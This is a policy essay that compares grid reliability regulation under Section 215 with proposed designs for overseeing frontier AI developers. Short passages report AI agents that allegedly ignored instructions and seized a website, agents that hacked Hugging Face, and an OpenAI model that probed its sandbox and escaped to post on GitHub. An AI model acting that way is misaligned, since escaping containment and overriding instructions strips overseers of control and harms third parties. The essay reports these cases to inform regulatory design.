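# Grid and Telecom Reliability Rules as a Template for Frontier AI Safety Oversight

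## What reliability regulation is, and why it has been proposed for AI

Reliability regulation requires the companies that run a shared network, such as a power grid or a telephone system, to keep it working. The most developed American example governs high-voltage electricity. A non-profit industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and power companies that break them face fines. Telephone carriers face lighter regulation, which requires them to report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2024 the policy analyst Christopher Covino proposed the grid system as a model for overseeing the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

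### One machine with many owners

Generators produce electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines bring it to homes and businesses. The bulk power system is the interconnected transmission network and the generation needed to keep it stable. It excludes local distribution lines. FERC explains that when a car knocks over a utility pole and a street loses power, the state's utility commission has jurisdiction.

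FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) describes each of North America's four separate grids as essentially one large machine. Each grid behaves this way for two physical reasons. First, nobody can yet store electricity cheaply in large quantities, so generators must produce it at the moment customers use it. Second, alternating current divides among all available paths, regardless of who owns the wires, and operators cannot direct it with a valve as they can gas. The sudden loss of a big generator in Kentucky lowers the frequency of the current from Miami to Toronto.

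A fault in one company's lines can black out its neighbours through what engineers call a cascading failure. When a line switches off, the power it was carrying moves at once to the remaining lines, which heat up, expand and sag. If one sags into a tree, it short-circuits and a protective relay (an automatic switch) disconnects it, which pushes still more power onto the rest.

The main defence is the N-1 criterion, which requires operators to run the system at all times so that it would survive the sudden loss of its single most important generator or line. Suppose three identical lines can each safely carry 100 megawatts. If they carry 240 in total, each carries 80, which is within its limit. But losing one would put 120 on each of the other two, so the operator is already breaking the rule and must reduce the total to 200. After an actual loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to restore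 the system to a state in which it could survive another.

A reliability standard turns this kind of engineering practice into a legal duty. Under Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the purpose is to have companies operate within the limits of their equipment so that a sudden disturbance does not lead to "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures". The standards require companies to train their operators, prepare back-up plans, cut back trees near transmission lines and protect their control systems from hackers. They cannot require anyone to build a new power plant or line. A company breaks the law by violating a standard, even if no blackout follows. Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts themselves, as FERC's staff put it.

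### From voluntary rules to mandatory ones

On November 9, 1965, a wrongly set relay disconnected a transmission line near the Ontario border. Other heavily loaded lines then disconnected too, a surge of power overwhelmed the network in western New York, and generators shut down because they had nowhere to send their output. About 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power, for up to thirteen hours.

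The industry responded in 1968 by creating NERC. It wrote operating rules, which utilities followed voluntarily out of reciprocity, peer pressure and the knowledge that a careless neighbour could black them out too. Large blackouts still hit New York City in 1977, the West Coast in 1982, and much of the West twice in the summer of 1996.

The largest of these blackouts occurred on August 14, 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the afternoon. From 14:14, computers and alarms were failing in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Between 15:05 and 15:57, the company lost three major transmission lines to overgrown trees, and the smaller lines around them could not carry the diverted power. Another major line tripped at 16:05:57, and by 16:12 the northeastern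 grid had broken into separate electrical islands. The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The task force sorted the causes into four groups. FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, its operators did not know the state of the grid, it had let trees grow into its lines, and the regional bodies meant to oversee the wider network gave no effective help in real time. NERC counted seven violations of its rules, four of them by FirstEnergy. The company's staff did not return the system to a safe condition after the first line failed, properly warn neighbouring systems, or use their tools for analysing what might fail next, and its monitoring equipment could not alert them to important changes. The other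 three concerned the Midwest Independent System Operator, the coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, which worked from data that were not live, failed to notify other coordinators, and had no agreed procedure with the neighbouring coordinator for problems near their shared boundary.

None of these violations carried a penalty, because NERC had no power to impose one. The task force also found fault with the rules themselves. Many were vague enough for companies to interpret as they liked, and NERC and the industry knew this but were slow to fix it. A company that failed an audit had no obligation to correct anything. NERC's policies contained no defined requirement for tree trimming, so inadequate trimming, the best-known cause of the blackout, is not listed by name among the seven violations. The task force also observed that NERC was not structurally independent of the industry it represented.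 The task force's top-ranked recommendation, out of 46, was that Congress make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

Congress did so in August 2005 through the Energy Policy Act, which added Section 215 and divided the work between FERC and an independent standards organization. FERC certified NERC for that role in July 2006. NERC had already submitted 107 proposed standards, which by FERC's account were largely the old voluntary guidelines in new form. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them, ordered significant improvements to 56 of those 83 (Federal Register, 2007), and held back the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. The rule took effect on June 18, 2007, almost four years after the blackout. This was slow, given that the industry had been writing and using such rules since the 1960s and its own standards body supported the change.

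### Outage reporting in telecommunications

The telecom regime relies on mandatory outage reporting. Wireline telephone companies have had to report major disruptions since 1992, and in 2004 the FCC extended the duty to wireless, cable and satellite providers. When an outage passes a set size, the carrier must report its start, duration, causes and effect on emergency calls through the Network Outage Reporting System (NORS). The FCC's *Network Outage Reporting System Information Sharing User Manual* (2022) describes the purpose as providing rapid, complete and accurate information on disruptions that could affect homeland security, public health or safety, and the economy. The filings are confidential, but under a 2021 rule change, federal, state, Tribal and territorial agencies that can show a "need to know" may read them and use them only for public safety work. A reporting rule is much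 easier to write than a reliability standard because it does not specify how a carrier must build or run its network.

### What regulators fear from frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Laws define the category with a threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training. Frontier models answer questions and write software, and they increasingly work as agents, which means that a person sets a goal and the model plans the steps and carries them out through other programs with little supervision. Thousands of copies of a model sometimes run at once, so a single flaw can appear in many places at the same time.

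Regulators worry that people will use such models to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks, and that developers will lose control of the models. In September 2026 the European Commission was investigating a case of the second problem from the previous May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*). A Commission spokesman said it was not the first such loss of control. By December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers dispute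 whether the EU's AI Act covers such events (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In AI regulation these are called safety incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, or escaped its developer's control.

### Covino's proposal

Covino made his case in an essay for the online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He begins by criticizing the U.S. Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024, which encouraged rules for organizations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, but left out the companies that develop it. He compares this to regulating drivers but not carmakers. As an example, he cites the security firm CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update led Delta to cancel flights. The airline faced investigations and lawsuits, while he expected CrowdStrike to avoid consequences.

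Covino argues that voluntary pledges and government purchasing rules would not correct this, so Congress has to act. It could give a government agency the power to write and enforce standards for developers, as California's bill SB 1047 originally proposed, but he thought industry lobbying and Republican opposition to regulation made that impossible at the federal level. For the grid, Congress let an existing industry association write the standards under a federal commission's oversight, which he calls "a good model for AI". He points to a bill, sponsored by Republicans and supported by industry, for a similar non-government regulator of cybersecurity at water utilities. AI developers would prefer no regulation, but in time they might accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. They had also laid some groundwork through their public safety commitments and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry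 group that could grow into a body like NERC.

He acknowledges that safety advocates will have valid concerns about companies policing themselves, regulatory capture (when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates) and lax standards. To address them, he proposes strong oversight by a technically competent agency, with input from civil society. He concedes that the solution is imperfect, that nobody is ready for it, and that the grid's version took decades to evolve, but he thinks the stakes are too high to wait for a perfect one.

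Most of this argument concerns what Congress might pass. It gives a reason to expect less resistance to a NERC for AI, but a pending bill on water utilities is weak evidence even for that, and Covino notes that small water utilities have far less lobbying power than technology giants. The essay offers much less on whether such a body would prevent harm. The history of the grid also supports self-regulation less than his short account suggests. The industry regulated itself without legal force from 1968 to 2007, and the task force found that arrangement inadequate. Section 215 requires the standards organization to be independent of the companies it regulates. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) accordingly describes the 2005 design as industry self-regulation and expertise combined with significant federal oversight. A forum of AI developers would begin roughly where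 NERC began in 1968, without the decades of tested operating rules that NERC could submit to FERC in 2006.

*Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025), a law article, accepts that self-regulation sufficed in earlier decades but argues that NERC is failing to adopt the new approaches that wind and solar power require. If an industry body struggles to keep up with changes in power generation, one overseeing AI may do worse, because AI models change within months. This objection seems more serious than political resistance, because stronger oversight does not by itself make a standards body faster.

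Behr (2026), in *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, reported that NERC is moving to draft standards for large AI data centers, whose volatile demand for power could set off cascading outages. Those standards would treat a data center as a very large customer of the grid and would not cover the behaviour of the models running inside it.

### Safety and continuity

"Reliability" can refer to two different duties. A safety duty requires a company to prevent its system from causing harm. A continuity-of-service duty requires it to keep the service available, to restore it promptly after a failure, or not to withdraw it without notice or permission. A hospital that relies on an AI model has an interest in both duties, which can conflict.

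The grid regime contains neither in full. Section 215 expressly withholds any power to set standards for the "adequacy or safety" of electric facilities or services. Whether a region has enough power plants is mostly a question for state and local authorities. The federal standards protect the stability of the network as a whole, and operators will cut off paying customers to preserve it, a practice called load shedding. On July 2, 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly disconnected a second line, and power failed across much of the West. When similar conditions returned the next day and the voltage around Boise began to collapse, an operator disconnected customers there to protect the wider system. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did not shed load in time, and 50 million people lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force later recommended legal protection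 for operators who shed load under approved guidelines, because operators who fear being sued may wait too long.

On the grid, a short interruption for some customers usually helps maintain service for everyone else. This trade-off is harder with AI, because a model can do damage by running as well as by failing. When agents broke into Hugging Face, no service went down, so there would have been nothing to record in a telecom-style outage report. The safe response to such an event may be to switch off a model for all its users at once, including those who depend on it and had no part in the incident. A strict continuity duty would give the developer a legal reason to hesitate. But rules designed only to prevent harm could leave a developer free to withdraw a model overnight, even if hospitals rely on it.

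Covino's essay does not distinguish loss of service, such as the cancelled flights in his CrowdStrike example, from catastrophic harm caused by AI models, which the California bill he discusses was meant to prevent. A standards body built to prevent loss of service would need different rules and different engineers to prevent catastrophic harm.

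## Deciding who writes the rules and who can overrule them

Congress left the drafting of reliability standards to a private body and gave FERC powers over it. Anyone designing a similar system for frontier AI has to decide how many such bodies to allow, who should govern and fund them, and what the government can do about a bad rule.

### How Section 215 divides the work

Under Section 215, "any person" may apply to become the Electric Reliability Organization, the body that develops and enforces standards, but FERC may certify only one. The section does not mention NERC, which had to apply for the role. A companion provision states that the certified body is not an agency of the US government.

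An applicant must show that it can develop and enforce standards that provide an adequate level of reliability. Its rules must make it independent of the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, while giving stakeholders fair representation in the choice of directors and keeping decisions balanced in every committee. These requirements are hard to reconcile because a standards body needs power companies' engineers, who know best how the equipment behaves, on its committees but cannot let their employers control the outcome. The body must also give public notice of proposed standards, take comments, offer fair hearings before it imposes penalties, and seek recognition in Canada and Mexico.

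The statute also requires the body to spread its charges equitably among end users. FERC's Order No. 672, *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006), defines net energy for load, which is roughly all the electricity an area uses, including line losses. NERC allocates its costs among areas roughly in proportion to this measure. Customers bear the cost in the end, and a utility that dislikes a ruling cannot punish NERC by withholding money.

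If FERC learns of a danger that no standard covers, it can order NERC to submit a standard on the matter, but NERC drafts the text. FERC may approve the draft if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but need not defer to NERC on how the standard would affect competition. If FERC disapproves of any part, it cannot correct the text itself and must remand the standard to NERC for further work. Only an approved standard is enforceable, so the danger stays uncovered while the draft goes back and forth.

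FERC has more power over NERC as an institution than over the standards NERC drafts. It can propose changes to NERC's internal rules and put them into effect after notice and comment. It can penalize a power company without waiting for NERC to act, and it can take action against NERC for disobeying an order. NERC may delegate enforcement to regional bodies, but FERC must approve each delegation agreement before it takes effect. These powers let FERC put strong pressure on a reluctant standards body, even though it cannot write the standards itself.

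States may also act to protect the safety, adequacy and reliability of electric service within their borders, as long as they do nothing inconsistent with a federal standard. If NERC or an affected company complains of a conflict, FERC has 90 days to decide and may suspend the state's action in the meantime. Only New York has express permission to set rules that produce greater reliability within the state, provided they do not reduce it elsewhere. One of the main disputes in Congress is now whether federal AI rules should set a minimum or displace state law. Section 215 offers a middle position that few AI proposals have taken up.

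### NERC and FINRA compared

In 2026 American policymakers looked mainly to finance for a model. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the industry, regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It is the best-known American self-regulatory organization, meaning a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under a government agency.

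An essay from the libertarian Cato Institute traces how this arrangement changed. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. The Maloney Act extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which eventually led to FINRA's predecessor. Gaps emerged between what the private bodies did and what the public needed, so in 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's authority to review their rules and disciplinary decisions, change those rules and write its own.

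| | NERC | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | All users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, by statute | Member firms, though most brokers cannot practically work without membership |
| Governance | Independent of the regulated companies, with stakeholders represented in the choice of directors | A mixed board on which public governors must outnumber industry ones |
| Funding | Charges spread among end users of electricity | The brokerage industry |
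| Severest sanction | Penalties, which can include limits on a company's operations | Expulsion, which can end a firm's business |
| Review of sanctions | FERC, on its own motion or at the company's request | The SEC |
| Government's power over rules | Approve, remand, or order a draft | Approve, and also alter |

The difference in membership matters most for the most severe sanction, expulsion. A power company must comply whether or not it belongs to NERC, so NERC has no membership to revoke, and expelling a utility would make no sense when its customers need electricity. FINRA can expel a broker, but in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not do so through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. NERC's penalties take effect less abruptly, no earlier than the 31st day after NERC notifies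 FERC, though a request for review does not suspend them unless FERC orders it. An AI body with FINRA's powers could shut a developer out of the market, which would also cut off every hospital or bank using its models. If a statute imposed the duty directly, as on the grid, the developer's membership would not be at stake.

An AI regulator would also be harder to fund. The grid has many paying customers, but only about five companies build frontier models. If each supplied a fifth of the regulator's budget, one company's threat to stop paying would be serious. A compulsory levy on AI services, with a federal agency approving the regulator's budget, would be the closest equivalent to NERC's charges. The small number of companies also weakens the grid's test of balance, which works better when large utilities, small utilities and big industrial customers have opposing interests and can check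 one another.

The SEC's power over FINRA's rules is a better template for AI oversight than FERC's power over grid standards. Since 1975 the SEC has been able to change a rule itself, whereas FERC can only remand one. A statute that copied Section 215 word for word would deny an AI regulator the power to change rules, even though a few months' delay can span the release of a new generation of models.

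Congress could place an AI standards body under whichever agency has the relevant expertise, though it would need to pass a law, as it did for both the grid and the brokers. For the grid, Section 215 authorizes FERC to certify a private body that proposes binding standards and imposes penalties, all subject to FERC's review. Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. That holds only on a narrow reading, because Section 215 never uses the phrase "self-regulatory organization" and requires its body to be independent of the companies it regulates.

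### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis proposed a FINRA for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, 2026. He runs Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier developers. The proposed body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI (models that anyone can download). Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need to pay for world-class researchers and the computing power to run large tests.

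At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to bypass safeguards. Once the tests proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would initially consult developers about them, then later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. In a serious enough situation, it could coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

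The plan is attractive because a private body can pay experts more than a federal agency can, and can change a test quickly, without a formal rulemaking. The plan also drew unusually wide support. Kahn reported endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI and usually an opponent of tech regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation.

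Despite the comparison with FINRA, much of what Hassabis describes is product testing. NERC's standards govern how companies behave at all times, whereas his body would examine a model shortly before its release and only encourage good practice in matters such as internal security and staff vetting. Some of the worst incidents have involved unreleased models. Kahn describes one at OpenAI that received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then broke out to post the results on GitHub. A review in the last 30 days before release would come too late to prevent such an incident.

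Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now directs a safety research organization, objected to the voluntary start. He understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. The grid's voluntary phase lasted almost four decades, which supports his objection.

Conflicts of interest are the most common complaint, and critics can point to examples from FINRA's record. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thought its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises lawyers in securities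 cases, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. These examples come from a political opponent, a former insider and a company that works in litigation against brokers, so they don't establish how often FINRA fails. But they do suggest that SEC supervision has not dispelled doubts about a regulator funded by the industry it regulates.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former government and policy specialists, compares industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that graded them. FINRA's majority of public governors is meant to prevent such conflicts of interest, but public members can acquire them too. The article therefore recommends that no AI company's money should fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested",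 although companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

That rule is stricter than anything in Section 215, but it would close only one channel of influence. According to the same article, people able to test frontier models properly have increasingly moved to the private sector. A standards body with neutral funding would still have to ask the companies' researchers how their models work, much as NERC depends on utility engineers. Balanced committees and limits on moving between jobs at the companies and the standards body would matter as much as its funding source.

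Testing frontier models would create a secrecy problem that FINRA has never faced. The tests may reveal a workable route to a biological weapon, and a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. The public would have little basis for trusting that body if intelligence agencies took over its work, but without their involvement, dangerous capabilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them. Order 672 includes procedures for nonpublic matters and cybersecurity, so the grid regime has some experience of keeping sensitive cases confidential, but AI testing would produce sensitive findings routinely.

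Access is easier to fix, because a statute could give outside testers a right of entry. At present they see a model at the company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release at a time. Measurement may be the hardest problem on the Council's list, because a better charter cannot solve it. Benchmarks stop being informative when models reach the top score, and a certificate issued on one day is weak evidence about a system that its developer keeps changing.

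The Cato essay makes a different objection, that a single body would hold too much power. That body would write the tests, investigate companies, judge disputes and block releases. The essay argues that concentrating these powers would invite the kind of growth in federal control seen in the SEC's history. It proposes several smaller bodies instead, each attached to an agency with expertise in its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, would set a common minimum standard so that companies could not seek out the most lenient reviewer.

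Section 215 does the opposite and allows only one body. The grid needed one because a disturbance crosses every company's territory. A frontier model also crosses the boundaries Cato draws between domains, since the same system can write malicious code and advise on pathogens, so it would need approval from several reviewers. No existing agency is an obvious fit for loss of control, and Cato leaves questions that do not fit a single domain to CAISI. Several testing bodies could still be useful, because one may find a weakness that another misses, but they would need one authority above them to settle disagreements.

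### A federal agency that can block a release

A second approach gives the government direct power to stop a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for a federal agency with this power, and members of Congress have proposed versions of the approach. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing program. The tests would include red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses.

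The first argument for this design is legitimacy. Stopping a company from selling its main product is among the most coercive things a regulator can do, and elected governments have a better claim to that power than a private board. Even Cato wants a federal agency to make these decisions, or to review them promptly before they become binding. An agency can also hold classified findings under existing rules, and it does not depend on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

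A company might accept government testing but resist a government veto. OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release, but CAISI could not block it, and the developer could proceed if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. An understaffed agency would miss deadlines, and models would be released untested. Blocking release until the review is complete would instead give the developer a reason to want a well-funded agency.

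CAISI's recent history makes that dependence worrying. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring people from frontier developers would protect the agency from conflicts of interest, but it would exclude many people who understand the technology.

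Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. A president could then pressure an AI regulator to hold back one company's model or approve another's. The same reasoning would apply to FERC, so a copy of the grid regime would lack the independent commission that Congress intended in 2005. A private body would still draft the standards, however, which would limit the president's direct control over their text.

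Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers accounting as a model. Professional associations set up an international committee for accounting standards in 1973, and for decades it worked as a club. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until it reformed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members had to leave their firms, and their salaries came from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto only appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis proposes a similar board for AI, plus auditors to check that developers follow its rules.

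His example is a good argument for separating the people who write standards from both industry and politicians. But it also depends heavily on governments, since the SEC's refusal forced the reform and national laws made the standards binding. A private AI board would need the same outside pressure, which FERC provides in the grid regime by deciding whether to approve each standard.

The American government has also interfered with frontier models without a new agency. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, after the discovery of a vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI takes no firm view on whether the decision was wise, but it criticizes the method because officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. A law that created an agency with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain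 the government as well as the developers.

### Private auditors with a government licence

In the third design, private companies check developers and a government agency licenses those companies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued for markets in which competing private regulators must achieve outcomes that government sets. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed private governance bodies of this kind for frontier AI. The main version in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925.

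The bill divides rule-writing between the Commerce Department and developers. The department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Each large developer would write, publish and comply with its own framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. For the very largest developers, an independent verification organization would also judge whether the framework and the company's practices were adequate.

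To obtain a licence, a verification organization would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, and how it would have developers correct deficiencies. Commerce would have to find the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan adequate. It would judge adequacy against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In NERC's terms, each verification organization would draft its own standard and Commerce would approve or reject it.

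Supporters expect licensing to create expertise that does not yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply giving CAISI more money to run the tests, because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. Licences would give them steady customers and attract investment to the field. If one auditor's methods fell behind, a competitor could offer better ones without waiting for a federal rule to change.

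Competition could also make auditors lenient, and the bill's drafters evidently foresaw this. The bill would bar developers from hiring a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. Verification organizations would have to report their funding sources. Commerce would revoke an organization's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organization had identified the problem in its report and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This would give auditors a strong reason to put weaknesses in writing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would also report each year on whether the auditing industry remained independent.

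The vaguest part of the bill is the definition that every licence would depend on. Weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of mass casualties requires numbers that nobody has, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A grid operator, by contrast, can calculate whether the system would survive losing its largest line. Until Commerce set a similarly definite test, it would have little basis for telling a lenient auditor from one with different assumptions.

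The bill would give Commerce 180 days to write the substantive minimum requirements for AI frameworks. Congress gave FERC the same amount of time in 2005, and FERC issued Order 672 two days before the deadline. But that order covered procedures for certifying a standards body and reviewing its work, while NERC wrote the technical standards.

### Standards set by government

In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), twenty advocacy groups urged the Senate to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than federal law. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and ARI itself, which campaigns for AI regulation.

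ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets out such a system in detail. Developers would contribute their knowledge to the standards but would not write them. A federal regulator would set minimum requirements, drawing on the companies' published commitments, analysis by CAISI, independent research and inspection results. It would revise them on a fixed cycle. If one company showed that a measure was feasible, the regulator could require it of the rest, and no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety. The requirements would apply to models used inside a company as well as those on sale, so they would cover incidents like the OpenAI sandbox escape.

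ARI's main disagreement with the FRONTIER Act is over who decides whether a company's framework is good enough. The Act would assign that decision to licensed organizations for the largest developers. Under ARI's approach, private auditors could eventually check whether a company follows its framework, but judging the framework itself would never be delegated because that judgment shapes the next round of standards.

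Private auditors would enter ARI's system gradually. Government examiners would do all the work at first, on the ground that no healthy market of auditors exists. Once the regulator certified that enough private capacity existed for a given kind of risk, each developer would choose an accredited auditor to work alongside the government. In the final phase, one auditor chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government would both examine the company, and federal examiners would still do some of the work. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one client. A marked difference between the two auditors' findings would prompt a review. The second audit seems the most useful of these safeguards, because the regulator can compare it with the work of the auditor the developer picked.

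The plan depends on the government hiring and keeping expert examiners, and CAISI's turnover shows how easily that can fail. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. The small number of developers helps. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that with about five frontier companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from nothing. That argument would weaken if the number of developers grew, as ARI expects.

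Two proposals from November 2026 show that this approach is gaining support. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have technical, security and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. It models these levels on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for pathogen laboratories. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, and dedicated examiners would work inside the companies. Such a scale would give developers and inspectors far more guidance than a general duty to be safe, provided the agencies could agree on how to measure a model's danger.

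Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy, a Republican, stressed outside checks on AI companies' work and room for states such as Utah to adopt their own safeguards. Jacobs, a Democrat, said that no industry gets to police itself. On that view, NERC is at best a partial model, because power companies' engineers help write its standards, even though FERC must approve them.

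In both these plans and the grid regime, companies supply technical knowledge and a federal agency decides which rules are binding. They differ mainly in who writes the first draft and what happens if the government objects to it. Private drafting suits an industry that already shares working rules, but frontier developers have only voluntary frameworks that each can revise at will. A reasonable compromise would let a private technical body draft detailed tests, while the agency sets minimum requirements and can write the standard itself if the body misses a deadline.

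### American policy in December 2026

By December 2026 Congress had not chosen any of these designs, and federal review of frontier models relied on executive action and voluntary cooperation. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by two members of Congress, called the order an important step but argued for a national law.

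The order's practical effect is hard to judge because the White House withheld the details of its review process from the public. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that officials had described the process in broad terms to a handful of technology companies. Civil society groups wrote to demand publication, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the document. ARI said the administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria. If that is right, the voluntary system was already partly a licensing regime, without the public standards or review that Section 215 guarantees to power companies.

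The administration also considered a self-regulatory body. In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that the SEC would oversee. A draft executive order then circulated inside the government, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the effort had lost momentum. By September, Gadinis described the Treasury's version as a body that would answer to a Treasury official. An executive order could have organized a voluntary body, but only Congress could have given it NERC's power to fine companies.

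An industry accord followed on September 29. Unlike Section 215, such an agreement can commit only the companies that join it. Some future frontier developers may not exist yet, so an accord among today's leaders would leave out more companies over time.

The Senate came closest to a compromise in September, when Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) explained that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden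 state AI laws. A duty of care doesn't require detailed standards at the outset, but it leaves an official or a court to decide later what counts as reasonable.

Semafor called this bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its prospects soon worsened. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* that Thune favoured guardrails for frontier models while Trump saw no role for Congress. On the day of the industry accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

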